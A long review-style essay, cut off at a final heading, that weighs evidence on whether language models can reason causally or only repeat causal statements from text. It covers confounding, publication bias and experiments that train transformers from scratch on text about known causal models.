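The weak claim in the parrot argument is that language models get their causal knowledge from text. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) states that a language model absorbs the ways scientific writing expresses causes, and that these correspond to real causes because the writers understood them. Pearl accepts this weak claim. It is almost certainly true of a model that has had only pretraining, since text is all the model has received.

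The strong claim, that a language model can do no more than repeat what the text states, needs evidence of its own. Later writers have sometimes treated the conjecture that language models are causal parrots as if it were that evidence. Zhijing Jin's thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), says that studies "have pointed out" that the models are causal parrots, though it does separate stored causal knowledge from skill at deriving causal conclusions from the information in a problem. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is more careful and says it is still unclear whether the models' causal reasoning is genuine.

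Besides their experiments, Zečević and colleagues give three general reasons for the strong claim. The first is the causal hierarchy theorem, but their own meta SCM shows how text can supply causal information despite the theorem. The second is that a language model contains no explicit causal equations. That is true of its design, but training could still produce something inside the network that serves the same function, and nobody can rule this out from the design alone. The third is that the models learn from text and not from physical measurements.

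### Whether understanding requires measurements

If "understanding" means learning from measurements, no experiment is needed to show that a model trained on text doesn't understand anything. Oddly, this definition also implies that a short program fitting a line to altitudes and temperatures would understand why mountains are cold, although it only computes a slope. A student who has read that air expands and cools as it rises would not understand this, even though the student, unlike the program, could explain why a heated cabin on the summit is warm.

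The definition would also count most people as parrots, since few of us have measured the effect of altitude on temperature. Zečević and colleagues themselves remark that people, like language models, simply recall this fact. In *Causality, LLMs & Abstractions*, an August 2023 interview on the Causal Bandits Podcast, Matej Zečević said that someone who learned a fact by doing the experiment and someone who learned it by reading the author's account are "indistinguishable" in how they answer a test.

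That seems right for a question about the fact itself. But the paper also makes a claim about behaviour, that mere knowledge does not generalise. If this is correct, the difference should show up as soon as the questions go beyond what the book said. We should then judge the learner by what it can do with the fact, however it learned it.

*Are LLMs on the path to AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that "stochastic parrots can reason causally" in what they write, but argues that GPT-4's correct counterfactual answers are essentially no evidence either way about whether anything inside the model reasons causally. This is fair for questions with familiar answers but goes too far for new questions, because correct answers to those at least show that the model isn't just repeating memorised sentences.

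### Combining facts that the text states separately

Suppose one article in the training text says that a new drug raises the level of a liver enzyme, and another says that the enzyme breaks down a common painkiller. No training text mentions taking the drug with the painkiller. A user asks a language model what would happen if a patient on the painkiller started the drug, and the model's answer is that the painkiller would wear off sooner.

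As stated in words, the conjecture implies that this should not happen, because the fact was not in the training data. But the formula allows it, and so does the definition of a meta SCM. That definition requires only that the meta SCM's observations can answer the question, and in the chocolate example they do so only when combined with another number.

A defender could reply that the model is still repeating something, because the training text also contains the rule for linking causes into chains. But a student who applies a textbook rule to a new problem is "repeating" in the same sense. If "repeating" includes applying a rule to new problems, the strong claim is no different from the weak one.

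A general rule also takes much less memory than stored answers. There are 7,893,600 possible causal chains of five different letters, and a model that only repeats causal statements would need a stored answer for each, whereas one rule covers them all. Zečević and colleagues argue that text could make a model fully causal only if the text contained infinitely many causal facts. That follows if each fact has to be learned separately, which is the point in dispute. If a model reliably draws unstated conclusions from stated facts, that should therefore count against the conjecture, even though everything it used came from text.

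### What the authors have said since

The paper's preprint has only one version, from August 2023. In his interview that month with the Causal Bandits Podcast, Zečević stressed that the conjecture was unproven. He called GPT-4's improvement "actually incredible", even allowing for contamination, but said his view had not changed because he still saw a conceptual difference between written knowledge and experimental data.

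In early 2024 Zečević, Dhami and Kersting helped to organise a workshop on their thesis, titled "Are Large Language Models Simply Causal Parrots?" According to AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 2* (2024), some participants were convinced that the answer was yes, and others thought it too early to tell. Lampinen told the workshop that language models can learn causal strategies that generalise, but that existing models had probably not been trained under the right conditions. At the same conference, Dhami told the Causal Bandits Podcast (*Causal Bandits @ AAAI 2024*) that language models are "not exactly causal". This is milder than the claim in their paper's abstract that language models "cannot be causal".

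### A prediction that separates repeating from inferring

The strong claim can be tested because it predicts that language models will fail on causal relations that no training sentence states. In the drug example, a model that only repeats statements would have to guess, while a model that can infer should do better than chance. If the training text did state the relation, both would answer correctly. Many published tests therefore can't settle the matter. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* that many of them can probably be solved by retrieving knowledge of the subject.

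*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, by Feng, Qu and colleagues, found that models are good at recognising causal relations that occur often in their training text. This doesn't show that models only repeat causal statements, because a model that can infer would also remember best what it had read most often. The informative cases are causal relations that the training text never states.

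It is hard to be sure that the training text never states a causal relation, because it might do so in other words, in another language or in a table. An experimenter can search the training text if the developer has published it, or write the training text from scratch. An experimenter can also put the causal facts in the prompt and choose them so that recalling the training text doesn't help. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, used causal structures that fit common sense, contradict it or make no sense.

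A model might get the drug question wrong only because it never learned about the enzyme, so the experimenter should first check that it knows both stated facts. A model could also get the question right by guessing the usual outcome, if most drug interactions in the training text weaken the second drug. A fair test would include an equal number of pairs in which the enzyme activates the second drug, so that raising the enzyme's level makes that drug stronger.

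## Hidden common causes and gaps in the written record

Even a language model that can combine stated facts is limited by what the text omits. If nobody records a common cause of two events, the text shows that they occur together but not why. In 2022 the machine learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that this is a lasting weakness of learning to predict a fixed dataset. They expected models trained this way to be causally confused, meaning wrong about what affects what, however much data developers add.

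### Shorts and ice cream

Kirk and Krueger's example is a person who tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny. Suppose that the person does each with probability 0.9 on a sunny day and 0.1 on any other day, and that wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream. A model trains on records of clothes and purchases that omit the weather.

In a town where half the days are sunny, 90% of the days in shorts are sunny, so the chance of ice cream on a day in shorts is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In a town where a tenth of the days are sunny, only half the days in shorts are sunny, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

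| Chance of ice cream | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both, mixed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| On days in shorts | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| On days without shorts | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| If someone makes people wear shorts every day | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Making people wear shorts doesn't change the weather, so they buy as much ice cream as they would have anyway.

A model that trains on the mixed records will learn 0.74, which is too low for one town and too high for the other. Adding records from a hundred more towns would only shift this figure with the average weather. If the records name the town, the model can learn 0.82 and 0.50 separately, and Kirk and Krueger accept that such labels would improve its predictions. But the labels don't show what a change of clothes would do, just as comparing two hospitals' notes did not show the drug's effect.

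A model can predict ice cream sales from how many people are wearing shorts, because hot weather increases both. The prediction becomes misleading when someone acts on it, for example if an ice cream seller gives away shorts to increase sales. Kirk and Krueger thought that causal confusion would probably stop models from reasoning with human concepts, but they were less sure that it would stop models from becoming highly capable. They also left open whether further training could fix it, and considered this the most important uncertainty in their argument.

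### Evans's reply

Text is rarely as bare as these records, since people often write down causes, such as that they wore shorts because it was hot. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, replied to Kirk and Krueger that models can learn from training text both particular causal facts, such as that the moon causes the tides, and general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation and that causes act locally. A model that has learned both could make reasonable guesses about new situations, even about what would happen if a model like itself began to act in the world.

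Another participant objected that babies learn about causes by experimenting. Evans answered that dropping things teaches babies basic physics but little about probabilistic relationships among three or more variables. The modern understanding of these relationships took centuries to develop, and people who haven't read about it often confuse correlation with causation.

The authors' answer distinguished between what a model says and how it works inside. They agreed that models would probably learn to imitate human talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning, but doubted that the skill would be robust. They were more sceptical that a model would come to use what it had read about causation in its own internal reasoning. They didn't rule it out, though, and wanted to see a demonstration. (They had themselves listed a version of Evans's idea among the possible remedies, which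 was to prompt a model for the causal knowledge it had read and then train it on the answers.)

Recent models are careful about causal claims mostly when the prompt calls for it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and two other models six business scenarios with a correlation that did not justify a causal conclusion. A cautious answer would admit this, name a specific problem such as a confounder and suggest further checks. Between 92% and 100% of each model's answers were cautious when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but only 7% to 18% were when it asked for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised that lower rate to between 71% and 100%.

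This supports Evans, since the models have clearly learned the general lesson, but it also supports the doubt about robustness. Okumura suspects that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution. Another possibility is that people who write business advice often leave out the caveats too. A model that merely imitates each kind of writing would then behave the same way. The recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because asking a model to reconsider practically tells it the answer.

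### Whether a better predictor finds the hidden cause

Another reply to Kirk and Krueger was that larger models would infer the weather on their own. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, since a better predictor can encode the same text in fewer bits. According to this argument, confused patterns compress text badly, so a model that keeps improving will eventually replace them with the true causal structure.

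Suppose a text mentions ten summer habits, such as wearing shorts and putting on sunscreen, and each depends only on whether it is sunny. A table of how often every combination occurs needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers. A model that represents the weather needs only 21, one for how often it is sunny and two for each habit. With two habits, however, the table needs three numbers and the weather model needs five, so compression gives no reason to prefer the weather model. The argument from compression is therefore strongest for hidden causes with many recorded effects. Severe illness is probably one of them, since even medical notes that never mention severity may record extra tests and longer hospital stays.

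*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment in the same discussion, similarly points out that a neural network can infer a variable that isn't named in its data. It compares this to Gregor Mendel, who worked out that plants inherit hidden factors long before anyone could observe them. One author replied that a network can guess at hidden variables but cannot determine which guess is right without labels or interventional data, and that Mendel had to intervene to find his factors.

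That answer is good for a table of clothes and purchases, where the causal hierarchy theorem applies, but weaker for text, because text also contains accounts of experiments such as Mendel's.

*CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether language models can tell when one statement explains another. Larger models were better at recognising valid explanations, but they were also more likely to see an explanation where two statements merely shared words or concepts.

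### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A related problem arises when a model trained on observations starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that opening a box is always followed by a prize. If the model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, it picks one at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

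The model has treated its own choice as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues distinguish this error from confounding in observational data. The model predicts the expert well and errs only when it acts in the expert's place.

The mistake can persist even against contrary evidence. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model plays machine 3 and loses, it should become less confident that machine 3 is the best, because a loss is three times as likely on one of the other machines. But the expert would be six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6 × ⅓ = 2, and becomes more confident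 after losing. In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best.

For a language model, the experts are the people who wrote the training text. Someone who writes that a scan showed a tumour has usually seen the scan. If a model writes that sentence without seeing a scan, it may predict the rest of the report as though the tumour were real.

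The remedy is for the model to treat its own earlier words as interventions, which carry no information about what came before them. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train a model to do this, but it requires an expert who can show, at each step, what they would have done in the model's place. In 2021 they regarded it as an open problem to train a model this way from a fixed record. They expected the error to be small when the model can already see most of what the expert knew. They also warned that retraining a model on text that includes its own output will only confirm its mistakes.

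### Causal claims that go beyond the evidence

People also put mistakes into the record. A researcher who had the hospital's notes without the severity column might write that the drug lowers recovery rates, and that sentence would look just like one based on a randomised trial.

*Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* rated 50 studies shared on social media, along with news coverage of them. Reviewers judged that 70% of the studies gave low or very low support for a causal conclusion, and only 6% gave high or very high support. Yet 20% of the academic articles and 44% of the media articles used strong causal language. The serious fault reviewers listed most often was failing to account for other variables, particularly confounders.

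An observational study that adjusts for the right confounders may justify causal wording, but some causal wording clearly goes too far. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, cites an earlier review that found causal wording in 60% of social work studies whose designs did not warrant firm causal conclusions. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) examined 60 studies from *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, and found that a fifth of them switched between causal and non-causal language within the same paper.

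The wording also depends on who is writing. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, analysed the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts and found causal claims more often among less experienced authors and smaller teams, even after controlling for study design and topic. They did not assess whether each paper's evidence justified its claim. Still, a model can't reliably infer how strong a study is from how strongly its conclusion is worded.

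A model that has read only a paper's abstract may get an overly strong version of its findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to state the main result more strongly than discussion sections did. A language model rated how confident the text sounded, and its ratings may be biased.

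### Results and facts that nobody writes down

Null results, in which an experiment finds no effect, often go unreported. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study finding that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results in a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. It also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of standard papers reported positive results, compared with only 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome.

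If Registered Reports and standard papers tested equally promising ideas, and every positive result was published, then journals would have published only about two of every 56 null results. The true share is probably higher, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, and some positive results in standard papers appear only after researchers analyse the data in several ways.

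Missing null results pose the same problem for a model as the missing weather. An experiment's outcome affects whether anyone writes about it, so null results are more likely to be absent from the text. Adding trial registries and Registered Reports would help, because they record experiments whatever the result, but adding more journals with the same publication habits would not. Evans's reply applies here too, since the training text also contains articles about publication bias, and a model could learn from them to discount a run of positive findings.

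Some published findings don't hold up, which leaves conflicting claims in the record. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites projects that replicated about 36% of 100 psychology studies and 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. Rates this low suggest that many of the original findings were wrong, although a failed replication doesn't prove it in any one case. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Many papers supported it until a large replication in 2016 found little evidence for it. A model trained to predict text has to predict both the early papers and the later ones, and a question phrased like the early papers might lead it to give the discredited answer.

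Writers leave out other facts because everyone knows them. Hospital staff don't write in their notes that a pill left in its bottle has no effect. Linguists use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It is harder to measure than publication bias because there is no registry of the facts people consider too obvious to mention. But obvious facts still affect what people write. If a character in a story drops a glass and then sweeps the floor, a model that predicts the sweeping has learned something about glass that the writer didn't state.

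### Whether models inherit the errors

Lee expects models that train on a literature full of successes to overestimate the chance that an experiment will work, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this directly. Several results support this indirectly. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), most models recognised every true causal hypothesis but accepted too many false ones. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models wrongly approved about 74% of weak research proposals. The rate was 77% for proposals written after the models' training data ended, so the models were not just remembering which papers had done well. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, standing in for human participants, sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

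These errors could have come from the literature or from later training that rewards agreeable answers. Models sometimes overstate a finding even when given a more careful version. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a result about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, and the odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high as in summaries by human experts. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Training can also produce causal errors that no text states, such as the post hoc error of assuming that whatever happened first was the cause.

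The best evidence against a general bias towards positive results comes from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* by Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026). They gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol related experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene. Half of the hypotheses were true. The models would rate a true hypothesis higher than a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities were too low overall. Their average squared error was no lower than if they had always answered 50%.

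A reader misled by publication bias should have overestimated the probabilities. The models' low estimates may still have been a sensible starting point, because most drugs don't affect most genes and Igoe and colleagues had deliberately balanced the test between true and false hypotheses. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

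The direction of the bias also differs between developers. Of the 16 models in *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 overestimated the probability of good outcomes relative to bad ones, but Anthropic's leading models did the reverse. Training after the first phase reduced the bias in every Qwen model tested and made every Llama model more optimistic, so the written record can't be the whole explanation.

Lee suggests measuring publication bias in each of several fields of medicine, by comparing published results with trial registries, and then checking whether models make larger errors in the more biased fields. Training that made a model agreeable would presumably affect every field equally, so if errors were clearly larger in the more biased fields, that would suggest they came from the literature.

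## Models trained from scratch on text with known causes

A commercial model's causal errors are hard to trace to its training text, because nobody outside the company knows everything that text contains. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing a program that invents structural causal models (SCMs), simulates them and prints the results as text, and then training a new model on that text alone. The SCMs' equations determine the right answer to every causal question, and the model can't have memorised those answers from the web. The experimenter can also leave every answer of a certain kind out of the training text and then test whether the model can supply those answers.

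### Counterfactuals that the text never answers

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, used this method to test Pearl's argument that systems trained to predict can learn only associations. They doubted this argument because ordinary text describes many interventions. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks to ten inches, and then eats a cake to see whether it will change her size again.

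Their SCMs have four variables, V₁ to V₄, and every equation has the same form:

V_j = w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij V_i + U_j

Here U_j is a small random disturbance, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the effect of an earlier variable on a later one. Each of these weights is −1, 0 or 1, and an effect of 0 means there is no arrow. With four constants and six possible arrows, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 SCMs.

The text is in an artificial language with two kinds of string, both of which begin with a four-letter name for the structural causal model (SCM). A data string lists any variables set by intervention and gives one noisy sample of the resulting values. An inference string states a counterfactual problem with one or two observed values and up to two interventions, then gives the correct average and spread for each variable.

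Suppose that V₁ = 1 + U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and that in one case V₁ was 1.2 and V₂ was 1.5. What would V₂ have been if V₁ had been −2? In this case U₂ was 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so V₂ would have been −2 + 0.3 = −1.7. Ignoring the observed values would give −2.0, the average result of setting V₁ to −2.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token of this text. Each of the 300 training rounds included ten strings of each kind for every SCM, except for 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs for which the model saw only data strings. To answer a counterfactual question about one of these 1,000, the model had to work out the equations from noisy samples and then apply a method of calculation it had seen used only on other SCMs.

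On those 1,000 SCMs, the model's predicted averages were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that gave the same average answer to every question. Since the text gives numbers to one decimal place, an error of 0.016 amounts to missing by a tenth on about one question in six. The model did no better on the SCMs for which it had read solved counterfactuals, where its error was 0.017.

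This is strong evidence against the causal parrots conjecture as Zečević and colleagues state it in words, because these answers were not in the training data. The weaker claim, that the model got all its causal knowledge from text, is true here by design.

### Reading and editing the network's SCM

The network could answer correctly without containing anything like an SCM, so Butkus and Kriegeskorte looked for one in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the network reads. They trained linear decoders, which compute weighted sums of the activations, to estimate each of an SCM's ten weights. The decoders used activations from just after the network had read only the SCM's four-letter name. The names are arbitrary, so any information about the weights had to come from what the network had learned.

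In the first two layers, the decoders did little better than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. In the seventh layer, they read the constant in the equation for V₁ correctly in every test case. They were right about the arrow from V₁ to V₂ 76% of the time, but about the constant for V₄ only 50% of the time. The network therefore seems to retrieve a description of the SCM when it processes the name. The decoders were much less accurate than the network's own answers, so the network must store the rest of the description in a form that a linear formula misses, or retrieve it after processing the question.

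A decoder can also find information that a network never uses. To check for this, Butkus and Kriegeskorte gave the network a question about an SCM with no arrow from V₁ to V₂. They adjusted the activations in the third layer until the decoder's output showed an arrow with a weight of 1, then let the network finish. Its answers changed from the correct ones for the original SCM to the correct ones for an SCM with the extra arrow.

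Changing one part of the supposed SCM changed the answers as the equations imply it should, which is the kind of evidence that a claim about an internal model needs. One such example would be weak evidence, especially as the third-layer decoder for this arrow was right only 40% of the time. In a thread about the full paper, Butkus (2025) says that it contains more quantitative results on these edits, and that the researchers also used small neural networks as decoders.

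*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports a similar finding for models trained on artificial regression problems, which involve predicting one number from others. The models could answer counterfactual questions about the problems, and a linear formula could recover the hidden quantity behind each problem from the models' activations.

### How much help the text gave

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's text was much more helpful for learning causal models than ordinary writing is. A special token, DO, marked every intervention, so the model didn't have to infer whether a record came from an experiment. Every string also named its structural causal model (SCM), which made it clear which records belonged together.

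A variable could affect only those with higher numbers, so the direction of any arrow was fixed in advance. The model had to learn which arrows existed and whether each effect was positive or negative. There were no hidden confounders, because each random disturbance entered only one equation.

The model read about 174 million solved counterfactuals (58,049 SCMs × 10 strings × 300 rounds), all of them correct. Even perfect experiments often leave counterfactual questions open, as with the untreated hospital patient. Here the experiments did settle the answers, because every equation was linear with an additive random disturbance. The solved examples all had this form, so the model could learn to rely on it as well as learn how to calculate the answers. A reader of the hospital's trial report has no such examples to learn from.

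The 1,000 test SCMs also closely resembled the others. Each differs in a single weight from 20 other SCMs, and the training text included solved counterfactuals for about 98% of all the SCMs. The model still had to infer the right ten weights for each test SCM, but it was combining familiar parts in a new way. The experiment doesn't show how the model would handle five variables or a different form of equation.

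### When correlation and effect have opposite signs

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) made the problem harder by hiding a common cause. In its test worlds, a hidden variable Z raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y. Z's influence is stronger, so X and Y are negatively correlated even though increasing X would increase Y. In one world, the correlation was −0.86 and the estimated effect of X was +0.53. The hospital's table shows the same pattern, known as Simpson's paradox.

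Butkus and Kriegeskorte's model learned and stored facts about particular SCMs. Xun's models, which had about 26 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), could not do this because every training example came from a new world. An example usually consisted of a few records from that world and a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value. The models could learn only a general method for using the records. To test them, Xun asked for Y at five settings of X and fitted a line through the answers. Raising X increased Y in the test worlds, so a rising line had the right sign, a falling line was reversed, and a nearly level one counted as flat.

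In Xun, training on a larger share of interventional data did not make the model better at getting the sign of X's effect right. As the share rose from none to all, with only observational records in the prompts, the proportion of worlds with the right sign went from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The lines became steeper, with the average slope growing from 0.169 to 0.384 in size, but they kept sloping the wrong way. The model learned from interventions that X has a large effect but copied its sign from the correlation in the prompt.

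Xun points out that this shortcut usually worked in training, because few pairs of variables had a hidden common cause and the correlation normally had the right sign. The shortcut also took time to develop. In the run with only interventional data, the model at first predicted the results of interventions better than it predicted ordinary observations, but by the end of training it predicted them worse.

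This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a prompt that contains only observational records gives a model little chance of spotting the exceptions. Xun's next comparison is more informative. It used models trained entirely on interventional questions, with different records in their prompts, and tested them on the same 50 worlds.

| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Flat | Reversed |
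|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the bottom row are no more than chance would produce, because the records are so noisy that even a perfect line-fitting program would get about 9% of the signs wrong. But the model's lines were too shallow, with an average slope 42% of the true one.

The mixed prompts, with four observational records and two interventional ones, contained evidence of the true effect. The model trained on them still got the sign of the effect backwards in 19 worlds.

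### Removing the observational records

The model trained on mixed prompts had learned to use interventional records but did not do so when observational records were present. When Xun deleted the observational records from its prompts, without training it further, the model got the sign right in seven of nine worlds, and its average slope rose from −9% to +56% of the true one. Doubling the number of interventional records from two to four while keeping the observational ones made no difference.

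The effect grew with the number of observational records. With four interventional records in the prompt, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds when there was one observational record, 22 when there were two and 17 when there were four. With two observational records, most of its errors were flat lines, but with four it more often reversed the sign.

In a separate test on 33 worlds, Xun kept four observational records in place but varied the numbers in them. The model got the sign right in 16 worlds with the true numbers, in 20 when Xun scrambled the numbers to destroy the correlation, and in 25 when they were all zeros. The model's answers therefore depended on the numbers, not just on the presence of records in that format.

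Xun also ran the model on each prompt twice, once with the true observational records and once with zeros in their place, then copied the activations at the records' positions from the run with zeros into the run with the true numbers. Copying at any layer except the last restored at least four-fifths of the lost slope, while copying at the last layer restored none. Copying activations from the rest of the prompt restored much less. An attempt to trace the effect to a few specific components failed, so the experiment shows where in the prompt the problem arises but not how the network produces it.

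### A bias towards positive effects

The 41 correct signs in the bottom row of the table should be interpreted with some caution, because X had a positive effect on Y in all 50 test worlds and throughout training. A model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50. Xun therefore adapted some problems from CLadder, a published set of causal questions in which effects can be negative. The model trained on interventional records alone got the sign wrong on 24 of the 27 problems with a confounder and a negative effect.

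Xun then trained new models on worlds where the effect was positive or negative at random. In worlds like those it had trained on, the new interventional-only model recovered 74% of the true slope. It could not have done this by always predicting an increase, so it must have inferred the sign from the records. On the CLadder problems, however, it still tended to predict positive effects. The new model trained on mixed prompts now produced almost flat lines, even in worlds like those it had trained on, so observational records still stopped a model from using interventional ones.

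### Results at about a billion parameters

Larger models were no better at sorting out the conflicting evidence. Xun trained two with 930 million parameters, and they did worse overall. The one trained only on interventional records got 14 of 50 signs right and reversed three. For the other 33, its answers hardly changed with X. The one trained on mixed prompts gave readable answers for 44 worlds, getting the sign right in 12 and reversing it in 14.

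Reversals were still much more common with mixed prompts (32% against 6%), but they mostly occurred in different worlds from before. Xun could not tell whether the two larger models responded so weakly because of their size or because of their training, which used the same number of steps as the small models' but a lower learning rate. The larger models may have had too little training, so they are a poor guide to how a well-trained large model would behave.

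Even so, Xun's results show a gap in the argument that text contains experiments. If a prompt includes both the hospital's notes and a report of its randomised trial, a model may have learned how to use each and still follow the notes, because doing so worked for most of its training examples. Real text has the advantage that it can explain why a trial is better evidence than notes. Xun's models had a vocabulary of 41 tokens and had never read such an explanation.

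### Training on the rules of causal reasoning

A model could also learn rules of causal reasoning from worked examples. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, trained a transformer with 67 million parameters on about 175,000 short problems such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." They trained it from scratch so that it could not have learned the rule from earlier training. The training problems used chains of three to six variables, while the tests used longer chains with the sentences in random order.

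Accuracy depended heavily on how varied the training problems were. The table gives the share of correct answers on tests that combined shuffled sentences, randomly reversed arrows and, in some cases, longer chains. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Variables in the problem | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one-way chains only | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Trained on some chains with reversed arrows too | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
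| GPT-4, with no examples in the prompt | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A model that had seen only one-way chains could rely on a shortcut, such as checking which name came first. Reversed arrows in the training data made that shortcut fail. This fits Pietsch's view that varied text pushes a model towards the relevant features. The model trained with reversed arrows also scored 0.68 on branching graphs with 12 variables, although it had never seen such graphs.

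This rule also applies to relations other than causation. The same training would work if "is an ancestor of" replaced "causes", because the task is to follow links. Vashishtha and colleagues also taught models a more distinctively causal rule called d-separation, which uses a causal graph to determine which variables are independent once the values of others are known. For example, burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but either could set off an alarm. If the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

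Models trained from scratch did less well on branching graphs. The best scored 0.70 with five variables, but none scored above 0.56 with 12. GPT-4 scored close to chance at both sizes. When Vashishtha and colleagues gave the same training to Llama 3.1, an existing language model with 8 billion parameters, its score rose from below 0.5 at both sizes to 0.80 with five variables and 0.67 with 12. Llama's pretraining evidently helped, though the experiment can't show which part of it did.

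Unlike pretraining, training in this study rewarded the model only for predicting the final "Yes" or "No". Vashishtha and colleagues chose this because it looked more promising in early trials than ordinary next-token prediction. The problems also stated every arrow in the causal graph and assumed no hidden confounders, so the models learned to reason about a given graph without having to find one.

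Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to follow causal chains from noisier demonstrations of the same rule in web text. They did not test this, but it is plausible because arguments of the form "A leads to B, which leads to C" are common.

### Causes among tokens and causes in the world

Several papers report that transformers learn "causal structure", but there the term refers to which tokens in a sequence affect which later tokens. These effects can run in the opposite direction to cause and effect in the events described. In the sentence about the wet street, "wet" helps to predict "rained", although the rain made the street wet.

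In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) proved that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how each token in a sequence depends on earlier ones, if the sequences meet standard causal assumptions and the order of the tokens is known. They then trained transformers on artificial sequences from mixtures of Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one or few before it. The transformers learned which tokens were independent of each other by ranking the possible next tokens correctly, without matching their exact probabilities.

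*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* uses the term in the same way. It proves that a two-layer transformer can implement the optimal statistical method for inferring, from examples in the prompt, which tokens depend on which. These results help explain how transformers predict text so well. But a model could learn exactly how each word in the hospital's notes depends on the words before it and still wrongly represent the drug as harmful.

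The two senses are closer in board games, because each token stands for a move that changes the board. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) studied one transformer trained on about 132,000 Othello games and another on 2.9 million chess games. The training text listed moves, without the rules or a picture of the board.

Rohekar and colleagues studied a transformer's last layer of attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. They treated the strength of attention between moves as if a linear SCM had produced it, and used standard independence tests to draw a causal graph for each game. In one Othello game, the graph had an arrow from Black's first move to Black's next move, which was possible because the first had flipped a disc. The graph had no arrow from Black's first move to White's move in between, which did not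 depend on it.

Rohekar and colleagues tested both transformers on games of random legal moves, which differ from games between people trying to win. The transformers made legal moves more often when the graph was clear-cut, meaning the independence tests gave more decisive results. The researchers also switched off some of the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Switching off the heads with the most clear-cut graphs reduced legal moves more than switching off those with the least clear-cut graphs.

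This suggests that the transformers use information that reflects how moves depend on each other. However, the scores measure how clear-cut a graph is, and a clear-cut graph can still be wrong. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures only associations between tokens, and that inferring the direction of causation from them requires further assumptions. One is that later tokens don't affect earlier ones. That is reasonable for moves in a game, but a sentence can mention an effect before its cause.

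### Whether good predictions reveal causes

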